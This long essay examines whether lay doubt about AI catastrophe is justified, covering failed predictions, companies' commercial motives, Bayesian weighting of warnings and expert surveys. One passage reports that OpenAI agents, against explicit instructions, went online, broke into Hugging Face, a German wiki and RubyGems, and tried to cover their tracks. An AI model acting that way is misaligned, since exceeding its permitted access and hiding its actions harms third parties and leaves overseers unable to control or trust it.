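Suppose a doubter can name ten predictions of catastrophe, all of which failed, and wants to estimate the chance that the next one comes true. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, gives the chance of success on the next trial as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) after *n* trials with *s* successes. With no successes in ten trials, that is 1 in 12, or about 8%.

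Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so each failure shifts belief towards small values of *p*. The average of *p* after ten failures is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)¹⁰ d*p* = (1/132) ÷ (1/11) = 1/12,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

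A 1 in 12 chance of extinction is enormous, even though a forecast with those odds can be ignored for most purposes. Few people would board a plane that had a 1 in 12 chance of crashing. Even a hundred failed predictions would lower the chance only to 1 in 102.

A doubter can fairly object to Laplace's starting point. Before any trials, the rule gives each prediction an even chance, which is far too high for a prediction that the world will end. Suppose the doubter instead starts by believing that one such prediction in a thousand comes true, and adds the ten failures to that thousand as ten more cases. The chance is then 1 in 1,010. This position is consistent, but the ten failures have hardly changed the estimate. The doubter's confidence came from the original 1 in 1,000, so the doubter needs to defend that figure.

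The result also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases from which someone estimates how likely a new case is. The Ledger's one success in five settled AI forecasts gives the next forecast a 2 in 7 chance of success. Someone who counts a thousand inventions, none of which caused extinction, gets a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next one will. Someone who fears AI might count encounters between a species and a more intelligent one, in which gorillas and chimpanzees have fared badly. AI belongs to all of these classes to some degree. Choosing between them means deciding which features of AI matter, such as whether it is more like a tool or a rival species, and the two sides already disagree about that.

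Scott Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten to people who choose a single case, such as old fears about coffee, and conclude that AI is safe. He replies that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming. Past false alarms would support a general rule only if someone showed that they outnumber ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. He adds that a listener learns almost nothing from an example the speaker went looking for, since everyone already knows that some fears are groundless. The same problem affects his own list, and an argument he admits he once liked, that scientists wrongly called nuclear chain reactions impossible.

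The frequency of such fears gives doubters a better argument. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes so many widely expected technological apocalypses, spreading through society in such similar ways, that the author suspects a common cause unrelated to their plausibility. If people predict doom whether or not there is danger, the fact that many now predict it is weak evidence of danger. The author adds that the reasoning behind each prediction still needs separate evaluation. Doubters can therefore discount the mood around AI, but not the argument about goals and control.

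Predictions of extinction pose a further difficulty, because no one would be alive to record a correct one. If a thousand planets each faced a danger with an even chance of killing everyone, about 500 would survive, and historians on all of them would write that the predictions had been wrong. If the chance were only 1 in 1,000, about 999 planets would survive, and their historians would write the same thing. Survivors would find a record of failed predictions whether the danger had been large or small.

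Philosophers disagree about whether our survival is evidence that past dangers were small. Some might argue that it is, because people are more likely to be around to read history on planets that faced less danger. Even if that is right, survival is strong evidence only against large risks. The chance of surviving ten dangers of 50% each is about 1 in 1,000, so our survival would make it hard to believe we had faced them. But the chance of surviving ten dangers of 1% each is about 90%, so ten failed prophecies can't rule out a risk of 1%.

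The problem doesn't arise for disasters that leave survivors, because historians can record warnings that came true as well as those that didn't. Engineers and journalists warned for years that a strong hurricane could flood New Orleans, and in 2005 one did. Virologists warned of a new pandemic before 2020. A list of failed warnings may also include some that didn't come true because people acted on them. In the 1970s chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and governments then agreed to phase the gases out.

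### When warnings come to nothing

Researchers call the drop in response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and found that they reacted less fearfully to the next one. In a 2009 paper, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for the same effect in American tornado records from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in that share raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%.

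False alarms don't always make people less likely to heed the next warning. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned residents of the South Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 had prompted evacuation orders and then come ashore elsewhere. They reported in 1998 that the false alarms had little influence on whether people would leave next time. The orders may still have seemed sensible because residents could follow each storm on television and see that it had nearly reached them. A family that shelters from a tornado and then sees a calm sky has less evidence that the warning was reasonable.

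Warnings about AI are closer to the tornado case. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 and nothing happened, the public couldn't see whether danger had come close. If the findings on tornadoes carry over, careless alarms about today's systems could leave people less willing to listen to a sound warning later. That gives people who fear AI catastrophe their own reason to be careful about predicting dates.

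Heeding warnings can be right even when most of them are false alarms. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and a forecaster who never raised one would miss many tornadoes. Sheltering is still sensible because it takes a few minutes and may save a life. Decision analysts say a precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *L* is the loss the precaution would prevent and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

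Whether a small chance of AI catastrophe justifies a precaution depends partly on what the precaution costs. Independent safety tests cost much less than a worldwide halt to development, so a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 could consistently support the tests and oppose the halt. The size of the possible disaster can't justify a precaution by itself, because then anyone could demand any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. The probability matters too, and it has to be estimated from evidence about AI rather than from a count of past predictions that failed.

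In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms made little difference, but telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. By that standard, the one-sentence statement of 2023 is a poor warning. It contains neither a date nor a probability, so it can't be proved wrong, and listeners can't learn from it how worried to be.

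### Doubt with a date on it

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which Sam Altman had compared to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. Many users were disappointed, perhaps unfairly, since it set benchmark records. Garrison Lovely describes the reaction in Washington in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an article for MIT Technology Review. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the doomers' predictions had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and said events had in effect disproved the idea of imminent AGI.

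Sacks had some evidence for his view. At the end of 2025, progress was running at about two thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*, METR's trial had found that AI slowed developers down, and the median expert expected AI to solve only 14% of a set of hard programming problems in the following year. A member of the public who concluded that the companies were overselling AI had read the news correctly. Krishnan's claim was too strong even then, because one disappointing product can't disprove a forecast about later ones. By November 2026, the expert forecasts of slow progress had turned out to be wrong, so someone who said "they always say this and it never happens" was leaving out a year in which much of what was predicted did happen.

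Redwood Research, an organisation that works on preventing AI systems from escaping human control, doubted Anthropic's forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, but did not dismiss the danger. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%. It defines "powerful AI" and describes what would have to happen first, so readers can check the estimate as easily as the forecast.

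Lay doubters can't be expected to do all of that, but the same test applies to them. The record of missed dates supports the claim "It won't happen by 2027", and anyone can check that claim at the end of 2027. If the year passes without AI that can replace human AI researchers, Lifland and colleagues' forecast will have been wrong, and doubters should have less trust in the next date the group gives. But the missed date would not be evidence about whether people could control such a system.

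## Does the commercial interest of AI companies justify the doubt?

AI companies can profit from frightening people, so someone who has heard about AI catastrophe only from them has learned little about how likely it is. That person's estimate should stay roughly where it was before the warning, not fall towards zero. Some people have also lost money by giving the same warning.

Critics who attribute AI companies' warnings of catastrophe to commercial interest make at least one of three charges. The first is that the warnings work as advertising, because a frightening product sounds powerful. The second is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm the companies are doing now. The third is that the companies seek regulatory capture, through safety rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. Evidence for one charge isn't evidence for the others, and the charges partly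 conflict, since a company that wants investors to expect enormous profits doesn't want a law that halts its research.

### Fear as an advertisement

Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the warnings work as advertising. He calls them "criti-hype", a word coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A machine that could end humanity must be extraordinarily capable, so the warning also gives investors a reason to invest. Seymour adds that the fear gives the companies an excuse to keep building, because they can say that careful people must build the dangerous technology before careless people do.

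Seymour accepts that the researchers who give the warnings believe them. This makes his charge stronger, because proving that they are sincere doesn't answer it. A company doesn't need to invent a danger if it can hire people who already fear it and let them talk.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* relies on timing. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI, and 17 days later the company raised $30 billion. But a company that warns constantly and raises money often will usually have issued a warning shortly before each deal. The article cites no investors who said that the warnings had persuaded them, and no finding that companies that warn raise more than similar companies that don't, either of which would be better evidence.

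In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too good at finding security flaws for general release, and gave access to only 11 organisations, including Google and JPMorgan Chase. Sam Altman of the rival company OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing". According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared Anthropic to someone who says he has built a bomb and was about to drop it on you, then offers you a shelter for $100 million, provided he picks you as a customer.

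Altman knows how AI companies market their products, but he also competes with Anthropic for customers. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* points out that he had himself signed letters about the threat of extinction and testified to Congress that AI needed regulation. By the autumn, OpenAI was holding back its own latest model over safety concerns, as Singal noted in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

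His comparison fits the Mythos announcement better than it fits warnings of extinction. A bank that hears that a model can break into computer systems has a reason to pay for early access, so that it can find its own weaknesses first, but a warning that future models may stop obeying their owners gives it a reason to stay away. The economics writer Noah Smith made this point in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026). He imagined seeing out a door-to-door salesman and calling the FBI because the man's microwave, though it cooks perfectly, also paralyses the family and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race.

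Smith's joke applies less well to investors than to customers. Someone who buys shares in an AI company is betting that it will do a large part of the world's work. If AI kills everyone instead, the investor is no worse off for having owned the shares, because people who didn't buy them die too. An investor who thinks only about money can therefore ignore the chance of extinction and consider only the company's expectation that it will build something immensely powerful. Seymour's charge survives as a claim about how the warnings affect share prices.

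### Fear as a distraction

Seymour's article also argues that talk of extinction distracts from other harms. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of the article, lists them. Employers can use the prospect of automation to hold down wages even where machines can't yet do the work, data centres consume large amounts of water and energy, and criminals can use poorly protected systems for fraud and blackmail. The journalist Karl Bode argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that the press covered an imaginary doomsday while ignoring that American regulators no longer function.

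Bode says there is no evidence that software is about to gain "full human awareness", but the argument for loss of control requires only that a system keep acting towards an outcome when people try to stop it. He also grants that criminals could use AI to develop biological weapons or take down a power grid, so he accepts much of the argument about misuse.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give the scholarly version of this doubt. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons between machines and people, and little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They argue that such speculation harms efforts to regulate the damage AI already does. They searched for papers in September 2024, before any of the incidents of 2026, and excluded work without peer review, which they note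 dominates the debate. The excluded work may be stronger or weaker than the papers they reviewed.

The charge combines a claim about effect with a claim about intent. There is some direct evidence of the effect on the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in 2025, in which about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. But one set of headlines is limited exposure, and the experiments didn't measure how legislators spend their time.

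Public agencies do have limited staff and money. Leigh Phillips, answering Seymour from the left in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute has moved from ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Phillips cites the institute as a credible body that takes the danger seriously, but its change of direction is also an example of what the critics fear. If an agency that used to examine unfair treatment by AI now examines hacking instead, people who are treated unfairly have one less agency to help them.

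The claim about intent is harder to believe. A company that wanted to keep politicians away from its water use and wage policies would be foolish to tell them that its product could kill everyone. Phillips reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until new safety rules were in place. Such a law would cost the companies far more than any law on data centre water use.

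### Fear as a route to regulation

Suppose a law required every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on outside safety tests. Anthropic could easily afford this, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank would be in financial trouble within two years. It would probably close or sell itself to a larger company, and either way the large companies would have one fewer competitor. A firm that expected this could sincerely call for strict rules and still profit from them. Altman suggested a motive of this kind when he said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify doing so.

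Critics on the American right often name a different beneficiary, the advocates of government regulation. The Daily Wire's *only a few people win from ai hysteria everyone else loses* (2026) described Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as a pitch for government control of AI. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, linked the timing of the warnings to a push for new regulation. Townhall (2026) quotes a conservative researcher who saw in the resignation a well-funded campaign to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion", but it also calls fear a marketing tactic for the companies. It is hard to see how one campaign could both promote the companies and regulate AI into oblivion, unless the rules destroyed only the smaller firms.

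The response to California's bill SB 1047 in 2024 is some evidence against the claim that the largest AI companies use fear of catastrophe to obtain safety laws that benefit them. The bill proposed mandatory safety tests and legal liability for catastrophic harm, but it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have had little effect on ordinary start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

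Doubters who say that AI rules "would just protect the big firms" may be wrong about SB 1047 but right about the licensing that Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023. He suggested a new agency that would license the most capable models, and licensing is a well-known way to keep competitors out. Whether a rule protects large firms depends on details such as who has to obey it and how much it costs a small company.

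A rule that protects a large firm can still address a real danger. In 2009 the United States gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported the law, and competitors called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because limits on advertising would make it harder to win smokers away from the leading brand. The competitors may have been right about the company's motive, but that motive had no bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer, which they do.

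### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and a short time at Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He announced his resignation on X. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report, reproduces most of what he wrote. He said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but are more frightened in private.

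He also gave his view of why such people keep building. He wrote that many at OpenAI have not fully taken in the danger, and that people at Anthropic understand it but are racing to get there first because they think nobody else will behave responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Seymour says the company approved Hubinger's post. If so, Hubinger risked less by writing it. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and admitting that it had no plan for controlling its product seems unlikely to have attracted buyers. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable",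 according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

Critics first pointed to Coxon's short time at Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, which relays his interview with the news site Axios, gives four months. Stauffer says six weeks, and Townhall says less than two months. If the shorter figures are right, he knew less about Anthropic than his tone suggested, but they don't affect what he could have learned in three years at OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He worried that competitive pressure would lead companies to cut corners, which is a prediction about the industry, not a report of wrongdoing.

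Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he left with no Anthropic shares. Staff had to stay six months before they owned any, and he left two months short of that by his own account and over four months short by Stauffer's. He gave up an award that could soon have made him rich, and he said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

But he still owned shares in OpenAI. If warnings of catastrophe raise the value of AI companies, as the advertising charge implies, his own warning could have made him richer. He was also asking governments to slow those companies down, however, which fits poorly with this theory. At Stanford University in November he called his OpenAI stake "blood money" but kept it, explaining, "I like money, bro." According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), people on social media mocked him, and a few days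 later he promised to give the stake's full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name. The pledge is weak evidence until he carries it out.

Townhall also looked into Coxon's funding. In 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns for strict AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic. An official at another Moskovitz charity and several AI risk campaigners were among the first people to share the resignation post. When a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any outside group, he answered, "Not at all." Townhall concedes that none of this necessarily disproves what he said.

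The scholarship explains his resignation poorly, because few people would give up a fortune in 2026 to repay $20,000 from 2022. It does suggest that he was already spending time with people who worry about the long-term future when he entered the industry. His worry probably didn't begin with something he saw at work, so a listener should not count it as an independent discovery by an engineer who started with no opinion.

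Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believe, because he worked with them and heard what they said in private. Doubters who say "they only say it to sell it" are most likely to be wrong about those beliefs. Coxon is a weaker witness to the danger itself, because nobody has yet built the systems he fears.

### What an interested warning is worth

How much should a warning from someone with something to sell change a listener's mind? The answer depends on how likely the person was to give the warning if the danger was real, and how likely if it was not. Suppose a listener begins with a 2% chance that AI catastrophe will happen. An AI company warns of it, and the listener thinks the company was 90% likely to do so if the danger is real and 60% likely to do so if it isn't, because fear helps its business either way. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of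 new evidence, gives

P(danger | warning) = (0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6) = 0.018 ÷ 0.606 ≈ 3%.

In 10,000 hypothetical worlds like ours, the danger is real in 200, and the company warns of it in 180 of those. The company also warns in 5,880 of the 9,800 worlds where the danger is not real. Someone who hears the warning is therefore in one of 6,060 worlds, and the danger is real in only 180 of them.

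| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's estimate afterwards, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains from fear | 90% | 60% | about 3% |
| A company that would warn whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 2% |
| A well-informed person with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | about 15.5% |

Nobody has measured these chances, so the table shows only how the reasoning works. A listener who thinks the company would say the same thing regardless of the facts should ignore the warning and keep the original 2%. Discounting a source removes its support for a claim without making the claim false. It also doesn't change how good the listener's original reasons were for choosing 2% instead of 1% or 20%.

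A company's warning should lower our estimate of the danger only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. A doubter could argue that lawyers at a company with a deadly product might tell everyone to keep quiet, so loud warnings would suggest that the company doesn't believe them. If the chance of a warning were 40% with a real danger and 60% without one, a warning would lower an estimate of 2% to about 1.3%. But Coxon says that executives are more frightened in private than in public, which is the opposite of what this argument assumes.

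The 60% in the first row is open to dispute. Makers of cigarettes and leaded petrol spent years telling the public their products were safe, and companies outside AI almost never say their products might kill everyone. If fear is bad for business, as Smith thinks, AI companies would rarely give false warnings, so their warnings deserve more weight. Altman seems to agree with Smith at least some of the time. On a podcast in August, he criticised the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses and failing to explain AI's benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026).

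The 15.5% in the last row depends on the warner's knowledge as well as his honesty. A warning from a sincere person who would have become frightened whether or not the danger was real is no better evidence than a warning from a company that always warns. A doubter can therefore accept that Coxon was sincere and gained nothing, and still stay at 2%, by arguing that people in his position can't tell whether the danger is real. That argument concerns how much experts know about future AI systems, not the companies' finances.

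### Warnings from before the companies existed

Scott Alexander calls all three charges "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). One of his arguments is that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he discussed superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped that they could cooperate. Amodei made much the same proposal in September 2026.

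The argument holds for other leaders too. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Both men helped to found OpenAI that December, so neither had invented the fear to raise the price of its shares.

But the early warnings also helped create the companies. Seymour notes that fear of dangerous AI was part of the reason OpenAI was founded, as a counterweight to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. People can sincerely hold a belief that also benefits them, especially one that implies they should receive billions of dollars. An old belief also doesn't explain why a company repeats it at a particular time. Amodei could have feared AI since 2013 and still chosen to publish his essay when investors were paying attention.

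Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. He cites a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, and the views of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left so that he could speak freely. If outsiders give the same warning, the companies' profits can't be the reason it exists, and this is the best reply to anyone who thinks the whole idea began as marketing.

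Alexander then lists people who left AI companies to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he resigned in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Such people have plainly made sacrifices for their views, but their departures are weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree. A researcher who thinks the danger is absurd has no reason to resign in protest, so the public hears mainly from those who are worried.

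Their warnings may also depend on one another. With the chances in the last row of the table, two well-informed, disinterested people who reached the same conclusion separately would raise the listener's estimate from 2% to about 62%. If the second person had merely adopted the first one's opinion, the estimate would stay at 15.5%. Kokotajlo was among the first to share Coxon's post, and a foundation that supports work on AI risk had paid Coxon's scholarship. Warnings from people who share friends, blogs and funders are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Bengio's warning has a stronger claim to count separately, because he spent decades building neural networks before he changed his mind.

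Alexander's verdict is therefore too sweeping. He shows that the companies did not make up the danger, and that people who own no shares in them fear it too. But a company can still use a sincere and widespread fear to attract investors, and Altman has accused Anthropic of doing nearly that.

### Pauses, promises and share sales

What companies do when caution costs them money is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, and within days the company shelved a new model over safety concerns. These decisions suggest that OpenAI saw a real danger, but not that it feared catastrophe. Its agents had been breaking into other people's systems, which could bring lawsuits and investigations, so both decisions make sense for a company worried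 only about hacking.

Altman also told Fortune that it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public in 2026, citing concern about AI safety as the main reason. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an Israeli report, acknowledges that the company may have planned the delay anyway. The delay also didn't leave OpenAI short of money, since private investors reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November.

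Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November, two months after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. It sold $81 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such offering ever, though the valuation fell to $1.3 trillion on the first day of trading. Buyers weren't put off by the warnings, as one would expect if the warnings were advertising. But they also had ordinary reasons to buy, since AI companies' revenue was growing faster than most forecasters had expected.

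The strongest evidence for distrust is that Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company rewrote its safety policy so that it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's defenders can say that a pause by one company achieves nothing if a less careful rival continues, but someone who had never meant the pledge might make the same argument as someone who feared catastrophe.

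Outsiders can't tell whether AI companies sincerely fear catastrophe by watching what they build, because a company with no fear could use the same argument about careless rivals to justify building quickly. They can see, however, that Anthropic gave up a safety commitment when keeping it might have meant falling behind. The Cumbrian farmers had learned from Sellafield's secrecy not to rely on its assurances, and people who remember Anthropic's commitment have similar grounds for doubting the next one. Their distrust is a good reason for independent inspection, but it doesn't make a dangerous AI system any less likely.

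OpenAI also handled this summer's hacking incidents more like an ordinary firm with an embarrassing problem than a company trying to make its products look terrifying. Singal recounts that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, until Hugging Face told it. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that OpenAI admitted another hack, of a German wiki, after Reuters had reported it. The company also confirmed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry, but insisted that their actions were "benign". A company with that aim would have announced these incidents first and played them up.

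Seymour interprets the Hugging Face attack differently. He says the agents did what their makers had set them up to do, because OpenAI had connected them to tools and loosened their safety restrictions for a test. That is a fair reason not to call it a rebellion. But Phillips points out that the agents had explicit instructions to stay off the web and tried to cover their tracks. The test conditions explain how the agents could attack, but not why they went online against instructions or tried to hide what they had done. People can argue about this evidence without first deciding whether OpenAI gains from fear.

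### People who profit from calm

Industry figures who dismiss the danger also have something to sell. Alexander notes that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The heads of smaller AI firms who described this summer's alarm as marketing or a plot against competition need customers and investors, as Anthropic does. In October, Altman told Politico that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026). He may be right, since people accept some harm from cars and medicines, but he also stands to make a lot of money if the world agrees.

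The arithmetic for a reassurance is the same as for a warning. Suppose an executive is 90% likely to call AI safe if it is safe, and 60% likely to call it safe if it is dangerous, because calm is good for sales. A listener who starts at 2% and hears the reassurance should move to

(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.9) = 0.012 ÷ 0.894 ≈ 1.3%.

That is a shift of less than one percentage point, about as small as the shift from 2% to 3% after the company's warning. A person who ignores Amodei because he sells AI but quotes LeCun, who also has a company, as an authority is applying the rule to only one of them. LeCun can reply, as Alexander does for Amodei, that he held his opinion long before he had a company. If that reply is good enough for one, it is good enough for both, and the listener has to compare their arguments.

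## Do experts agree enough to serve as the measure of lay error?

AI researchers agree on several facts that bear on AI catastrophe, but not on how likely it is. In one large survey, about a quarter put the probability at 1% or less and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. Anyone who marked lay people wrong for thinking catastrophe very unlikely would have to mark many researchers wrong too.

The mental-models approach works well when experts have settled the question, as they have for radon. A coder can mark a doubt about AI catastrophe as wrong only if experts' views on it are settled enough.

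### Asking researchers for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group with links to the AI safety community, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest round in Hungarian. In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 10% replied. It removed people it had invited by mistake, analysed answers from 1,580, and published the results in September 2026.

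The main question has hardly changed between rounds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes the 2023 wording, in which respondents estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024, when the mean was 18.3%.

Each researcher received one of three versions of the question at random. Across all three, 51% of the 1,489 answers were at least 10%, and 26% were at least 25%. Hanania adds in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter were 1% or less. Four typical respondents might therefore have answered 0.5%, 5%, 15% and 50%. Hanania advises non-experts that they can usually trust a consensus, but says this field "can't agree on anything", which is true at least of the probability of extinction.

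AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 round addresses fairly well the concern that, with so few replies, worried researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group, so a few activists can't have produced that figure. But the survey missed most of the profession. It probably missed staff at the leading AI companies especially, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

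Small changes in wording also change the answers a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round, in which some researchers estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI advances in general and others the chance of catastrophe from human inability to control AI. The median was 5% in the first group and 10% in the second, although the first question covers every catastrophe that the second does. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation until 2098. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Because the answers depend so much on wording, they are poor evidence that 10% is a better estimate than 3%, though they are good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously.

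### Asking researchers what worries them

A survey by University College London gives nearly the opposite impression. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam did most of the sorting of 3,718 answers by hand.

| What researchers named | Share of answers |
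|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, such as incorrect use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Existential risk came sixteenth in the full list. That rank slightly understates concern about AI catastrophe, because researchers who named loss of control or human disempowerment (1.0%) had the same or a similar outcome in mind. The three categories together account for at most 8.4%, and probably less, since one answer could fall into several. More researchers named hype than extinction. One of them complained, and many lay doubters would agree, that people either overhype AI or see it as evil, as though they lived in a science-fiction film, when they ought to understand it about as well as they understand a washing machine.

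AI Impacts criticises the UCL team's survey for its 4% response rate and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed responses. AI Impacts has its own survey to defend, but 4% is very low. Even so, the different questions would explain most of the contrast even if the sampling were sound.

A computer scientist might think there is a 10% chance that AI will one day destroy humanity and be certain that people are already using it to make fake election videos. If AI Impacts asks her for a probability, she will say 10%. If the UCL team asks what worries her most, she may well say fake videos, and her 10% will go unrecorded. An open question gets people to name what is foremost in their minds, while a question about extinction makes everyone consider it, including people who have never thought about it and may answer with a small round number.

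AI Impacts also asked its respondents how concerned they were about various developments over the next thirty years, and their answers were similar to those in the UCL survey. Among respondents, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but only 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. The two surveys are therefore compatible. Many researchers think extinction is a real possibility, but few consider it their greatest worry.

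Karanam's conclusion that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat therefore goes too far. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that critics of the 2023 round objected to framing the question around extinction. They have a point, since few researchers raise the subject unprompted. But asking directly can still reveal important concerns that researchers wouldn't raise themselves.

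### Do the least informed worry least?

Field divides experts into two camps, those who see future AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent, but the sample was small and uneven. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics. At most about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme to which Field belonged.

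In the sample, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Also, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, an objection one might expect from a lay doubter.

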